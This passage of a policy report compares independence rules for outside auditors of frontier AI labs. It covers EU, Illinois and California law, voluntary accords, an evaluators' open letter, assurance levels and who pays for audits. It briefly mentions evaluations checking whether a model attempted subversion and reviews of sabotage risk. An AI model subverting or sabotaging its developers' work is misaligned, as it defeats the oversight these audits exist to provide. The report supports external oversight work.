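Both sides could be describing the same arrangement. Six people could easily spend four months reviewing the records of a frontier model's complete training run. But in November OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models" for the first stage alone, so a single run would be less than it announced. Training records would also provide little evidence of whether a model later attempted subversion when employees used it for their own work.

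Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If they are right, Apollo can at least report which claims it could not test.

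## Independence rules for outside AI auditors

Apollo and OpenAI had to negotiate their terms in private because no law set out what an outside evaluator could see or publish. Illinois and California passed laws on independent AI auditors in 2026, but the main rules will not apply until 2028 or 2029. The European Union's older rules for two similar jobs offer a useful comparison.

### The data protection officer and the platform auditor

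The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, requires public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 bars the employer from telling the officer how to do the job, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to top management and can have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

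An officer's protection against dismissal has limits. An employer can dismiss an officer and give another reason, and the two sides then argue about the real one, much as OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed have done. The officer also advises and monitors but cannot order the employer to stop. The AI Act gives no such protection to the people who oversee high-risk systems.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform publishes the report and can remove confidential material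 from it, but the European Commission receives the complete version. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks the Act up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, had passed the state House 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the new audits to those under the Digital Services Act.

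The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the results. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and can limit note-taking.

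The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires the company to write, publish and follow its own rules for catastrophic risks. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. At Anthropic, this would presumably mean examining the Responsible Scaling Officer's position, which the company's policy does not clearly define.

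The auditor only has to check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. A company whose framework tolerated a 5 per cent chance of disaster could pass its audit by following it faithfully. One argument for this approach is that an auditor can more easily establish whether a company ran a promised test than whether society should accept a given risk. But the approach doesn't require anyone outside the company to decide what risk is acceptable.

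The company, not the auditor, publishes the report, and has 30 days to do so. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The audit provisions do not entitle them to the full report, even on request, so an official who suspected the company of redacting too much would need another legal power to check. METR can object publicly to a redaction at Anthropic, but SB 315 gives auditors no such right and lets companies impose confidentiality requirements on them.

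The law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a concealed test result would be protected only if another law applied. Auditors may therefore have trouble getting staff to talk, as Apollo could at OpenAI.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A platform of that size could be fined $30 million under the Digital Services Act. For the largest laboratories, which earn tens of billions of dollars a year, the embarrassment of a bad report would probably matter more than the fine.

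### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on the same day in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Neither requires an AI company to hire an auditor.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the more detailed conflict-of-interest rules. The state's Government Operations Agency must set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. A registered auditor:

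- cannot have a financial, business or employment relationship likely to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count
- cannot audit systems or controls it helped to design or run
- cannot assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the audited matters at the company in the past 12 months

Auditors also cannot discuss a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from working there for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

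The auditor gives its report to the company and must list any gaps in its evidence or access. The law does not require anyone to publish the report. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets the same agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an organisation is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on it operationally. The organisation can charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on its findings. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the sponsor, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill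 to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to take part by protecting them in court if a certified model harmed someone. An early draft let a company use the certificate as a defence against a lawsuit, and a later one had the court presume that the company had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive, so fewer companies may volunteer. But the legislature was probably right to remove the protection, because a certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been very valuable, and companies would have looked for the most lenient organisation to issue it.

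A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the federal government license and oversee similar organisations and requiring large developers to hire them (DLA Piper, 2026).

### A European code and an American accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators for their most advanced models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test their models and disclose the results responsibly, either through legal action or through technical measures such as closing a researcher's account. Neither the Illinois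 law nor the two California laws contain an equivalent promise. The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties in the Act itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much shorter. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

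1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The last layer is useful because it gets an auditor's bad findings to the board even if managers might want to hide them. But the four commitments do not define "independent", set a deadline or penalty, or mention the auditor's pay, access or right to publish. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultant whose report only the board reads. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The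 companies will meet to agree on standards themselves.

The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense as the technology develops. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027.

### What evaluators want

Evaluators and researchers have set out stricter terms of their own. More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It contains five conditions:

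1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and contract terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact their reports only through a time-limited process and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
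4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will continue if they publish some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Apollo's contract does not meet the last condition, because OpenAI limits which employees Apollo can talk to freely. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which is also its investment partner, conflicts with the first condition. The third condition is weaker than it looks, because the signatories accept redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding most of the key evidence in METR's November study.

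Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit if companies had to admit more evaluators. These signatories also know better than most people how a company can obstruct an evaluation.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum terms for outside evaluations, as an example of what the industry should adopt more widely. It also points to early use of the standard by the same three organisations. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring AEF-1, but an evaluator can refuse a contract that does not meet it or tell readers which terms were missing.

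The table compares the conditions in the letter with three of the laws.

| | EU platform audits | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | Evaluators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction | No financial interest likely to impair independence | Company does not own or govern the evaluator |
| Other business | No related services for 12 months before or after | No separate rule | No relationship likely to impair independence | No other significant business |
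| Payment | Company pays, whatever the result | Company pays, whatever the result | Reasonable pay allowed | Not dependent on findings |
| Rotation | After ten years | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Access | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | All materials reasonably necessary | No right of access | Same as comparable senior staff |
| Publication | Company publishes; regulators get the full report | Company publishes a redacted report | No duty to publish | Public findings and evidence, with limited redactions |
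| Retaliation | Company must not hamper or unduly influence the audit | Protects some company staff who report dangers | Protects the auditor's own staff | Protects the evaluators |

Only the platform rules require rotation. The other rules may omit it deliberately, because few organisations can examine a frontier laboratory. If only three could, and one did other business with the laboratory, replacing the current auditor would leave one choice. But auditors can grow lenient with familiar clients, which is a reason to limit how long an auditor can serve the same client once there are enough auditors.

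### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both approve a company after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, which the paper equates with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading companies. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet.

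Suppose a company claims it tested its latest model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. An auditor at AAL-1 might read the test report and try a few questions on the model. At AAL-2, the auditor might also go through the original records and interview the people who ran the test. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company released the same model it tested. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk was well below AAL-4, and METR admitted that the company could have manipulated the review.

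SB 315 requires an auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, but not to assign the audit an assurance level. Many readers will see only that the company passed. An annual audit can also go out of date quickly. If the auditor finishes in March and the company releases a new model in May, the new model goes unaudited for ten months. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

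They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The agency that runs California's registry could do part of this job, although registration alone is weak evidence of an auditor's skill.

### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its auditor. The company creates the risk and can afford the audit, and funding grows with the number of companies that need audits. Illinois and California both allow this.

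A ban on fees that depend on results removes only the crudest conflict. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If a harsh report makes the client 25 percentage points more likely to leave, the auditor can expect to lose

$$0.25 \times 5 \times \$2\text{ million} = \$2.5\text{ million}$$

in future fees, which is more than it earned from the report. The company never has to mention this, and it has broken no rule, because the fee for the report was fixed. A single term of several years that the company could not cut short would remove most of the problem, but none of the American laws requires one.

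A pooled levy would deal with it more directly. All the large developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would choose and pay the auditors. The Gujarat pollution experiment offers some support for this. It would be a fairly small step for Illinois, which is already set to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering SB 315.

The objection to assigning auditors at random is that AI auditors are much less interchangeable than people who measure smoke. A random draw could send a company biologists to examine its cybersecurity, or an auditor that works closely with its main competitor. The public body would therefore have to match auditors to companies, and would need its own expertise to do that well.

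Donors already fund METR's work, so it can criticise a company without losing a fee from it, and can study questions that no customer would pay to have answered. But donors have interests too. Some may own shares in an AI company, and others may want AI development to slow down. Donors can also stop giving, so a state cannot rely on donations to fund a compulsory annual audit.

Governments can pay for evaluations through taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute, and can give their evaluators legal powers. A company cannot end the arrangement because it dislikes a report, but a new government can end it, and governments often want their AI companies to succeed. Governments also struggle to match the salaries of the laboratories that employ most of the experts. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

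A levy seems the best of these options for compulsory audits, because the company neither chooses the auditor nor pays it directly. Philanthropy is better suited to research that goes beyond the legal requirements, such as METR's study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

### An audit law that few people enforced

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from screening candidates with an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

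These independence rules are reasonable, but the law has other weaknesses. It leaves out disability and lets an employer keep using the tool whatever the audit finds. If a tool selects 20 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women, the auditor reports that it selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men, and the employer meets this part of the law by publishing that figure. The law also covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and a company that decides its tool is not covered has no duty to say so.

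New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints in about two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one that seemed not to comply. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not proven, but the difference is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

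The department relied mainly on complaints, a poor way to enforce this law because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved. They are least likely to find out when the employer ignores the law. The comptroller's staff also placed test calls to the city's helpline to report problems, and most of the calls never reached the department.

SB 315 avoids at least one of these weaknesses. It covers companies based on their computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than the role of a hiring tool. From January 2027, each large developer must also file a disclosure statement or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone will be able to see whether a well-known laboratory is missing. Judging whether a laboratory's auditor did a good job will be harder, especially for officials who receive only the redacted report.
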